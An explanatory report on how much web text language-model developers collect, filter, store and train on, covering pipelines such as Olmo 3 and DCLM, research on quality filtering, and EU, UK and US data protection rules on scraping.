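# Data minimisation in pretraining: what keeping less costs and what keeping everything risks

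## What is pretraining data, and where can a developer choose to keep less of it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from examples to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers build in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says this stage often needs the most data and computation. In post-training, developers then use smaller, more selective datasets to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks.

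Pretraining data is the text used in the first stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers collect, clean and standardise raw material from across the internet before training starts. They collect far more than they use, and they often store the rest. A developer who wants to hold less text for privacy, legal or safety reasons can therefore cut at several points, though a cut at one point may not reduce the amount of text at the others.

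### One page's route from the web to a model

Suppose a member of a gardening forum asks about tomato blight and signs her post with her full name. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and follows their links, fetches the page. Many developers rely on crawls by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes archives of the web. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, so the same forum post can enter the archive many times over the years.

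The archive holds the page as the server sent it, with menus, adverts and layout code around the post. Developers run extraction software to pull out the main text. Common Crawl also supplies a ready-made plain-text version, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, uses the raw files instead because the plain-text version keeps menu text and other clutter.

By now the developer has a stored copy of the post, and nobody has yet decided whether it is of any use. This order of events is normal. In the four steps of scraping that the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out, the data reach the storage location before anyone cleans them. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities.)

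Developers filter the data next. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest public account of this step. The developers started from 104 Common Crawl archives and dropped pages that came from known spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or were not recognised as English by a language classifier.

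They then removed duplicates in three passes. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of each document's text and discards documents whose fingerprints match. Fuzzy deduplication finds near copies, such as an article that appears on several sites under different headers. The developers kept the most recently crawled version of these. The last pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more within and across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

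| Stage for Olmo 3's web text | Documents left | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The drop in the last row comes from ranking and mixing. Software sorted the surviving documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands. The quality classifier learned from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and a sample of general web text as bad ones, so a high score means only that a document resembles the good examples. To decide how much to take from each topic, the developers trained many very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the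 best one. The final mix omits low-ranked documents and repeats high-ranked ones. The forum post has a good chance of being included if it reads like a helpful explanation.

None of these steps checks for the gardener's name, but some developers add one that does. The pipeline for *K2-V2* (2025), another openly documented model, includes a step to remove personally identifiable information from web text. Olmo 3's developers applied a similar filter to their collection of academic PDFs and found that it had to account for the type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement may both link a person to an employer, but only the paper's author meant to publish that information. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it.

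### Training, and the terms that go with it

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Two collections of books that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 held 67 billion tokens, or about 50 billion words, according to an article linked in the newsletter Ben's Bites.

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that does come next. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in some text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026)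 uses a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so pure guessing produces a loss of about 10.8. The best model in the paper's main comparison reached 3.37, which is equivalent to guessing among about 29 tokens.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 10²⁴ FLOPs. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. Developers who run short of text can train for several epochs, though each repetition helps less.

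Copies of the text remain after training. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in a lawsuit that authors brought against the AI company Anthropic, traces what happened to a single book. Engineers copied it from a central library into a training set, made a cleaned copy, converted that into tokens, and copied the tokens repeatedly during training, while the library copy stayed in place. A developer who wants to delete the data therefore has to find several copies. The model may also hold some of the data, because models sometimes memorise, or store in their parameters, information specific to particular training documents. Users can sometimes get a model to output this information.

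### How much of the pool developers use

The pool is all the text a developer has collected, before any filtering. The largest public pool for research is DCLM-Pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's archives up to 2022. Researchers filtered it to make DCLM-Baseline, which has about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

Much of the other 98% consists of copies. Removing exact duplicates, before most other filtering, cut *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Much of the rest is in other languages. When Mohri and colleagues applied the DCLM filters to a random sample of the pool, the English filter alone discarded 72% of the tokens. The full set of rule-based filters left 13%, and deduplication and the quality classifier reduced this to 2.1%. That last figure is a little higher than for the whole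 pool, probably because a small sample contains fewer copies. The discarded text also includes ordinary English prose that a classifier ranked low, which is the part researchers disagree about.

Deduplication also protects privacy less than one might expect from the amount of data it removes. Removing nineteen of twenty copies of the forum post shrinks the dataset and may make the post harder to memorise, but the remaining copy still contains the gardener's name.

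### Collecting, storing and training on less

A developer can limit collection without changing anything else. To collect recent Turkish text, *MoganBert-TR* looked up the Turkish records in the index that accompanies each monthly crawl and downloaded only the corresponding parts of the archive files. This left no text in other languages to store securely, filter or delete.

OpenAI reduced what it stored by deleting the two book collections mentioned above in mid-2022, after it stopped training on them in late 2021, according to the litigation timeline on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). The company said it deleted them because it was no longer using them. According to a court ruling reported by ArcaMax, these are the only training datasets that OpenAI says it has deleted. GPT-3 had already been trained on the books, so whatever it had memorised from them remained in its parameters.

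Anthropic did the reverse, training on less while storing as much as before. It had downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate sites and used portions of them to train models. The court found that Anthropic later became reluctant to train on pirated books "for legal reasons" but kept them under a plan to "store everything forever". The court accepted the training as fair use but not the permanent library of pirated copies.

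Each of these decisions affects a different risk. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, distinguishes attackers who break into the stored data from those who have access only to the trained model. The second group may try to work out whether a given document was in the training data (membership inference) or to recover the document itself (extraction). Filtering the training set does not protect the archive from a breach, because a thief can read the stolen documents without a model. If a model has already been trained, attackers can still try to extract data from it after the developer deletes the archive. The EDPB notes that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model.

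The training data also determines how exposed the model is to poisoning, in which an attacker plants text on the web so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A poisoned page that is archived but not used for training doesn't affect the model.

Collecting less has the widest effect, because a developer cannot lose or train on data it never fetched. Staab and colleagues point out that protection early in the process often covers later stages too, while protection designed for the finished model relies on everyone who handled the data earlier being trustworthy. Collecting less has a more limited effect when the source is public. The pages that the Turkish developers did not collect are still in Common Crawl's archive, and any other developer can download them.

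Two principles of European data protection law apply at every stage where the text contains personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Data minimisation allows a developer to process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Purpose limitation requires a developer to collect personal data for specified and legitimate purposes, and not to use them later in ways that conflict with those purposes. Neither principle sets a maximum size for a dataset, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that a developer may train on large volumes of data. But it is hard to judge which data are necessary, because it is hard to know in advance what a model will need.

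### The case for keeping everything

The main argument for keeping the whole pool is that future models may be able to use data that developers discard today. Older archives have already been useful to later projects. Olmo 3's developers reused text that others had extracted for DCLM-Pool. They also replaced an older collection of mathematical web pages with FineMath, whose makers had to reprocess the original Common Crawl pages to preserve the mathematical notation.

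Demand for text is growing as well. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, more than five times the size of DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues point out that, by the usual rule for matching data to model size, DCLM-Baseline is already too small for a trillion-parameter model, even if the developer repeats the data.

In their own experiments, models trained on unfiltered samples of Common Crawl achieved a lower loss, given enough compute, than models trained on any of the filtered versions they tried. From this they predict that the entire 240-trillion-token pool could become a better choice than one standard filtered version of it at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about a million times the compute of the larger Olmo 3 model, and the prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. It is a reason to think that discarded text may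 have value one day, but not evidence that it has value to developers now.

Not every developer has to keep its own copy of the text. A developer that deletes its copy of public web pages can usually download them again from Common Crawl, as long as the archive stays online and the law still permits its use. Other material is harder to replace. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. If Anthropic deleted those scans, it would have to buy the books again.

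## What do data protection rules ask of a developer who scrapes the web?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to scraping whenever the scraped text includes personal data, and any large crawl of the web will include some. Collecting, storing, organising and retrieving that data all count as processing, so a developer needs a justification for each, even if nobody trains on the archive.

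Article 5(1)(b) of the regulation sets out purpose limitation, and Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimisation. Minimisation depends on purpose limitation, because nobody can judge whether a piece of data is necessary without knowing what it is for. Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

These rules still apply to personal data published on an open web page. According to the EDPB, posting on such a page is not consent to scraping. The absence of a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner tells crawlers what they may fetch, is not consent either. When one organisation scrapes a dataset and another trains on it, each is in principle responsible for its own processing, so a company that starts from Common Crawl has to justify its own copy.

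### Before, during and after the crawl

The EDPB's Guidelines 03/2026 give the most detailed advice. The EU's regulators adopted version 1.0 for public consultation on 7 July 2026, and the final text may differ. The guidelines show how the authorities that enforce the law interpret it, but they are not law themselves.

The guidelines allow large training sets, but under them, a developer should assess which personal data the model needs before scraping, and leave out the rest.

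| When | Recommended steps | What they reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria for what to fetch; map the data; consider synthetic (artificially generated) data; leave out categories that are not needed, such as bank transactions or location data; skip sites used mainly by children and sites that clearly oppose scraping | Text collected, and so everything after it |
| During collection | Filter out data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers | Text stored |
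| After collection | Where feasible, substitute synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise personal data | Text trained on, and text stored if the developer changes the archive too |

(To pseudonymise data is to replace names and other direct identifiers with substitutes that someone with additional information could reverse.)

The emphasis on early decisions doesn't fit common practice well. A pipeline like Olmo 3's, which starts from ready-made crawls and trains on about 1% of the documents, does nearly all its selecting after collection. Filters that work by format can also recognise a telephone number with a short rule, but they miss personal names, which follow no such pattern, so the gardener's signature would remain in the data.

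Developers must also tell people what they are doing with their data. The EDPB accepts that contacting everyone whose data is in a crawl may be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one of its examples, a developer collects forum and social media pages going back 20 years that contain no direct identifiers, and a public notice is enough if other safeguards are in place. In another, a developer scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses appear in the data, and must inform each of them. A public notice should list the sources as fully as possible, which is easier for a developer who chose them than for one who let a crawler follow every link.

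### Legitimate interest

Processing also needs a legal basis. Consent is rarely practical for scraping because the developer has no relationship with the people concerned, so most companies rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains the three conditions a developer must meet to do so.

The developer must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated, and "real and present, not speculative". Building a conversational assistant can qualify, but keeping text because some unspecified future model might use it seems a much weaker interest. The EDPB says regulators may consider whether the processing violates intellectual property rights when they decide if an interest is lawful.

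Next, the processing must be necessary for that interest. Regulators ask whether it would achieve the purpose, and whether a less intrusive method would do so equally well. In the 2026 guidelines, the EDPB suggests that narrower collection criteria, "rather than scraping a wide part of the internet", may be crucial to passing this test. The opinion is stricter, stating that using personal data is not necessary if a model that involves none could serve the purpose. Neither document gives a threshold, or an example of a crawl that failed the test because it was too wide. To decide how much data to collect, a developer would need a way to measure what each kind contributes.

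Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's example, users can expect scraping on a content-sharing platform that doesn't prohibit it and tells them it may happen, but not on one that blocks crawlers and states that nobody may use their data to develop AI.

The guidelines also describe a text model that would generally pass. Its developer uses only freely accessible pages on which people have manifestly made the content public themselves, leaves out copyright material whose owners have objected, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. The gardener's signed post fits this description but a page on which a neighbour complains about her does not, and a crawler cannot easily tell the two apart.

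Developers can tip the balance in their favour by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires. In the opinion, the EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training set with fake ones, which it notes may suit language models in particular. It also suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object. Waiting means storing the text for longer, so protecting people's rights can conflict with keeping data for the shortest possible time.

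Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item, the collector could not separate the items when collecting them, and no exception applies. A developer who crawls billions of pages would find this rule very hard to satisfy if it were applied literally.

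The EDPB draws on an earlier case about search engines, *GC and Others*, in which the court applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data to a search engine's operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The regulators think this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally while trying not to. The developer must filter out such data beforehand, delete what slips through as soon as it is found, test the model for leaks and monitor its output. The regulators add that this is not a general exemption, and that the activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. That resemblance is open to question, because a developer cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model the way a search engine can remove a link on request.

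### Anonymous models and unlawful training

A developer who deletes the text after training may still have obligations, because the model itself may contain personal data. According to the EDPB, a trained model is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Assessing this likelihood means considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

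A low average rate of leakage would not meet this standard if a few people's details were easy to extract. Regulators may also expect more testing of a publicly available model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

To support a claim that its model is anonymous, a developer can show how it chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out and how well the model resisted known attacks. It can also cite techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. If the documentation does not support the claim, a regulator may find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. Records of what went into the training set are therefore useful even after the set is deleted.

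If the training was unlawful, regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the data concerned. If partial erasure is impossible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. A developer who can find and remove the offending documents is better placed to avoid such an order.

If a developer scraped training data unlawfully, the effect on later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the same company keeps using it, regulators take the earlier breach into account when they assess the new processing. A different company that adopts the model should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation,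 and the earlier breach should not affect it. Regulators can still act against the original scraping.

### Is "a general-purpose model" a purpose?

Whether data is necessary depends on the purpose of collecting it, which the developer defines. If a company says it is collecting text "to develop a general-purpose AI model", it is hard to name a document that this purpose excludes, because a language model can learn something about a language, a subject or a way of writing from almost any document.

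Data minimisation restricts collection more when the purpose is narrow. *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*, from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025), gives an example. A pharmaceutical company asked the French data protection authority, CNIL, for permission to process the records of every active patient at the medical centres taking part in a study. CNIL refused because most of the patients did not have prostate cancer, the disease being studied. It could tell which records were unnecessary because the company had a specific question to answer.

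The EDPB expects developers to describe their purpose in "a certain degree of detail", such as the type of model, its expected functions and whatever they already know about its use. That might include whether the model is for research or commercial purposes, and for internal use or sale. The 2026 guidelines also recommend that developers of general-purpose models describe their objective in building them, even when they have not settled on a precise use.

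A detailed statement of purpose can exclude kinds of data and identifying details, but it does little to limit the amount of ordinary prose a developer collects. If a company specified a commercial assistant that answers questions in English, writes prose and helps with programming, it would struggle to justify collecting Finnish medical forums or tables of bank transactions. If the company also said that the assistant is not meant to provide information about private individuals, it would have little reason to keep their names, though it might still want the text around them. Neither limit would rule out a gardener's advice on tomato blight, or a million similar posts.

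CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and its funders include the firm and more than 85 member companies. It argues that data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary and proportionate for a legitimate aim, and is meant "not to mandate data reduction at the expense of effectiveness or utility". Pretraining needs large and varied datasets, and developers often discover which data matter only after testing a model. CIPL therefore wants regulators to interpret purposes flexibly, allow socially beneficial reuse, and let developers keep data for as long as they can document a need.

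The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein hold that minimisation means more than using less data, and that developers may need large datasets to prevent biased results. But the bias argument is strongest for something like a recruitment tool, where developers need to know applicants' race or gender to check that the tool treats them fairly. It is a much weaker reason to collect whatever personal details a general crawl picks up.

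The argument about unpredictability is hard to reconcile with CIPL's own position that personal data should be processed "only when essential, not merely useful", and not "just in case". If developers cannot know in advance which data will matter, then at the time of collection they can show only that the data might be useful. CIPL proposes periodic review and documented reasons for retention, which would limit how long developers store data more than how much they collect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also disputes the assumption that more data automatically makes a better system, and stresses well-curated datasets.

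Lawyers disagree over how much effectiveness should count. In the opinion, the EDPB quotes two Advocates General, who advise the Court of Justice before it rules. Athanasios Rantos wrote in the Meta case that it is not enough for processing "merely to be of use to the controller". Miguel Poiares Maduro argued in *Huber*, a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents, that a less intrusive alternative need not be the most effective one if it can "perform adequately". The court's judgment in *Huber* was more lenient, accepting that a central register could be necessary if it helped the authorities apply residence law more effectively.

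The legal scholar Cécile de Terwangne, whose commentary CIPL cites, notes that the court has sometimes required "strict necessity". Her examples include rulings on the mass retention of communications data and on data transfers to the United States, which are fairly different situations from a private company building a training set.

Under the EDPB's own test, an alternative must work "just as effectively", so CIPL is right that utility counts. The standard of success is still in dispute. If the purpose is to build the best possible model, a developer can argue that any document that lowers the loss slightly is necessary, but if the purpose is to provide an assistant that can do certain things well, the developer could leave out a great deal of text and still achieve it. The regulators have asked for enough detail to make the second reading possible, but they have not required that reading.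 For now, "a general-purpose model" is a weak limit by itself, and the balancing test and the rules on sensitive data restrain developers more.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is negotiating changes to these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems with personal data.

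EU member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed course more than once. In April 2026 they opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that the idea was back in the draft by 21 May. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

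According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Council wants the article, now numbered 88bis, to let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The balancing test and the right to object would remain. Sensitive data could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. This resembles what the EDPB has already inferred from the search engine case, but it would give developers a firmer legal footing.

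The Council would keep the existing definition of personal data. It would also provide that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. That could matter to developers who buy pseudonymised datasets.

The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan a "digital expropriation". It argues that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing, which is a fair criticism, since a reference to existing duties adds little. It also argues that processing for AI would automatically become lawful, which goes further than Cornelißen's account supports. A company relying on Article 6(1)(f) would still have to pass its necessity and balancing tests. But it would be harder to argue that commercial AI training fails the balancing test if the legislature had singled it out as a legitimate interest.

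None of this is law yet, although a separate part of the package, which delays deadlines in the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen, and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Opponents are still trying to change the outcome. On 19 November the French human rights organisation LDH published *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), an appeal to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

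### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main principles when it left the EU. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects developers to state what personal data they need for the system's use and tells them not to process more just because it might be useful later, according to CIPL's summary of its guidance. This position is close to the EU's, and neither sets a numerical limit.

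The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws differ. According to CIPL, sixteen states, including Virginia and Texas, limit collection to what is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes a business has disclosed to the consumer. A business can therefore collect more by disclosing a broader purpose, which is the same weakness as in Europe.

Maryland's rule is stricter. As CIPL describes it, a business may collect only personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to providing a specific product or service the consumer has requested. The gardener has requested nothing from an AI developer, so on its face this test would leave little room to use her data. However, both Virginia's and Maryland's privacy statutes exclude publicly available information from their definition of personal data. Much of what a crawler collects from the open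 web, including posts on open forums, is therefore likely to fall outside them. Maryland's wording matters more for data that a company gathers from its own customers.

### Text that is about nobody

All these rules concern personal data. If a dataset mixes personal and other data, the GDPR applies only to the personal part. Weapon-making instructions that name nobody contain no personal data, and neither does a page that an attacker has planted to change a model's behaviour. A filter designed to find names and telephone numbers would miss both.

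To keep information about people accurate, the EDPB recommends that developers scrape from reliable sources, record when they did so and check random samples before training. These steps might also catch some text planted to poison a model, but a developer could follow every recommendation on personal data and still train on a poisoned page.

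## Does a filtered dataset make a better model than everything?

If a model trained on a tenth of a crawl performed as well as one trained on all of it, a developer would struggle to argue that the other nine tenths were necessary. Researchers have made this comparison many times. With the compute available to them, filtered data usually produced better models, often by a wide margin. This advantage shrinks as compute grows, and in some recent experiments it disappears.

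In these experiments, a filter selects training data from a pool of text that somebody has already collected. The filter can't make that selection without the pool, so a finding that 2% of the text is enough for training doesn't show that anyone could have collected only that 2%.

### How developers choose documents

Heuristic filters are simple rules, like the ones Olmo 3's developers used to drop very short or repetitive pages. The developers of C4, an early public dataset, dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, which removes most menus and headings. They also dropped pages that contained a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of computer code. Another common rule discards pages that contain hardly any everyday words such as "the" and "with".

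Some rules remove far more text than others for a similar benefit. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules while building FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They trained small models that differed only in their data. The punctuation rule brought the largest improvement of any single rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. All the other rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%.

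Classifier-based quality filters, such as the one used for Olmo 3, score each page by comparing it with a set of good examples and a sample of ordinary web text. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, such as the top 10%.

To deduplicate their data, Penedo and colleagues looked for near copies with a method called MinHash. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If a proportion *s* of the five-word runs in two documents appears in both, the chance that the method flags them is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That is about 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and almost 100% when it is 0.9.

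Removing more copies doesn't always improve the model. Penedo and colleagues first removed near copies across all 96 Common Crawl archives, starting with the newest, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. The resulting models were hardly better than models trained with the copies left in. The researchers then compared the text they had kept from one 2013 archive with the text they had removed, and the removed text produced the better model. The kept text, about a tenth of that archive, contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, probably because decent pages tend to stay online and turn up again in later archives, so their 2013 copies were removed. Removing near copies only within each archive left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

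The last method, pruning by difficulty, ranks examples by how hard they are to learn. A developer trains a model briefly, measures its error on each example, and discards either the easiest or the hardest examples.

### The early case for pruning

The best-known argument that developers could do well with much less data came from work on how difficult training examples are. Error usually falls as a power of the amount of training data, so each further improvement takes more data than the last. In one language model, reducing the loss from about 3.4 to 2.8 took ten times as much text. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that data is this inefficient because most randomly chosen examples repeat what a model has already learned. They suggested that error could fall exponentially instead, given a good enough way of ranking examples.

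This result comes from an analysis of a perceptron, a very simple model that sorts points into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them. Points are harder to classify the closer they are to the boundary. When data is scarce, keeping the easy points works better, because the model must first find the boundary's rough position. When data is plentiful, the easy points add little and the hard ones are worth more.

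To get the exponential improvement, a developer has to keep a smaller fraction of the data each time the pool grows. If the fraction stays constant, improvement follows the old power law again. In this theory, a small and efficient training set has to be chosen from a very large collection, so the theory offers little help to someone who wants to collect less.

The ranking also has to be accurate. If the boundary used to score examples is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, the theory predicts that, with a large pool, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

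Sorscher and colleagues tested their predictions on image classifiers and found that performance improved faster than a power law. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they could discard 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly at that scale. They ran no experiments on text, but suggested that large unlabelled datasets might allow heavier pruning.

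*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the more ambitious claim. It argues that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less, because performance then drops significantly. Developers of language models routinely keep much less than that, but they select differently. A common filter keeps text that is *easy* for a small language model to predict, since a web page that is very hard to predict may be gibberish.

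### Strict filters and benchmark scores

The strongest evidence for strict text filtering comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DCLM-Pool and DCLM-Baseline. Its 416 experiments used a fixed model design and training procedure at each of five scales, so that differences in the results would come from the data. The main score averages results from 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result 100.

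Models of 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when their training data was filtered only by rules. Adding a simple classifier based on words and word pairs raised the score to 30.2, the highest of any method tested. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. Favouring pages that other pages link to gave 26.1, which is worse than using the rules alone.

The choice of good examples for the classifier made a larger difference. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the classifier that filtered their data was trained on Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it was trained on chatbot instructions and popular plain-language explanations. Stricter filtering also raised scores, from 38.7 when the top 20% of documents were kept to 39.8 for the top 15% and 41.0 for the top 10%.

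Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects where random guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

Another strict filter gave a similar result. FineWeb-Edu contains the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated most educational, and Penedo and colleagues report that models trained on it did "dramatically better" on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Results also vary between strict filters. Li and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and another on the same number from DCLM-Baseline. The first scored 37.3% on MMLU and the second scored 50.8%.

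The design of these comparisons favoured strict filters. At every scale, Li and colleagues supplied a pool with about 57 times as many tokens as each model would train on, so a filter that kept 2% of the pool left roughly enough text to train the model with little repetition. They found that the ranking of datasets was stable across scales, with a correlation of 0.98 between models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. But the ratio of pool to training text was the same at every scale, so they did not test what happens when the good text runs out.

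### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a quality filter works only partly by finding text similar to a set of good examples. They filtered a 32-trillion-token web dataset using several such sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, but it often made the same models worse at predicting the good examples themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained without the filter.

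This happens because the classifier scores a page by how much more common that sort of page is among the good examples than in the crawl. Suppose encyclopaedia-style pages make up 40% of the good examples and 20% of the crawl, while worked answers to science questions make up 5% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 50, so the science answers rank far higher, though they are much less typical of the good examples. A strict filter therefore favours text unlike the ordinary web, and passes over kinds of page that are common in both the good examples and the crawl.

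Nait Saada and colleagues selected the top 20% of the dataset, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% on the science test. They then used that 20% as a very large set of good examples to train a second classifier. A model trained on the top 1% of what that classifier chose reached 53.8%.

The researchers conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that developers should not use it to pick out "a tiny 'golden' subset". In their own results, however, accuracy on the science test usually kept rising as the filter became stricter, partly because the filter selects text that resembles the test. If the filter's scores measured quality in general, one might expect training on high-scoring text to make models better at predicting low-scoring text too, but in another experiment it did not do so consistently. A benchmark gain from strict filtering may partly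 reflect a good match between the data and the benchmark, so a developer who wants a model for other purposes can't assume that the discarded text was useless.

### Lighter filtering as compute grows

Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, deliberately selected pretraining data that resembles benchmarks. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), converts benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into lists of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Each page in the sample gets a high score if it is unusually close to at least one question. A fast classifier trained on these scores then predicts scores for the rest of the pool.

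The researchers trained more than 500 models. On average, models trained on data selected by BETR needed about half the compute to match the accuracy of models trained on the DCLM classifier's selection, and about a fifth to match models trained on the unfiltered pool, which had already gone through rule-based cleaning. But when the researchers aimed BETR at ten popular benchmarks, the resulting models did worse on 39 other tests than models trained on the DCLM selection.

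More importantly for the amount of data, Mizrahi and colleagues varied how much of the pool they kept. They tried the top 3%, 10%, 30% and all of it. The top 3% worked best below about 10²¹ FLOPs, the top 10% around 10²², and the top 30% beyond 10²³. They summarise the trend with a formula in which *F* is the percentage to keep and *C* is the compute in FLOPs:

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

Multiplying the compute by 10,000 therefore multiplies the best share by ten. For a model that uses 10²⁴ FLOPs, like the larger Olmo 3 model, the formula gives 40%. The best share reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is less than the largest developers already use.

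That last figure is uncertain. The models behind the formula were trained with at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the researchers note that another kind of curve may fit better near 100%. Their pool was also much cleaner than a raw crawl, because its makers had already filtered and deduplicated it and added 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-written paraphrases. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept model size fixed and trained for longer, the best share rose much more slowly.

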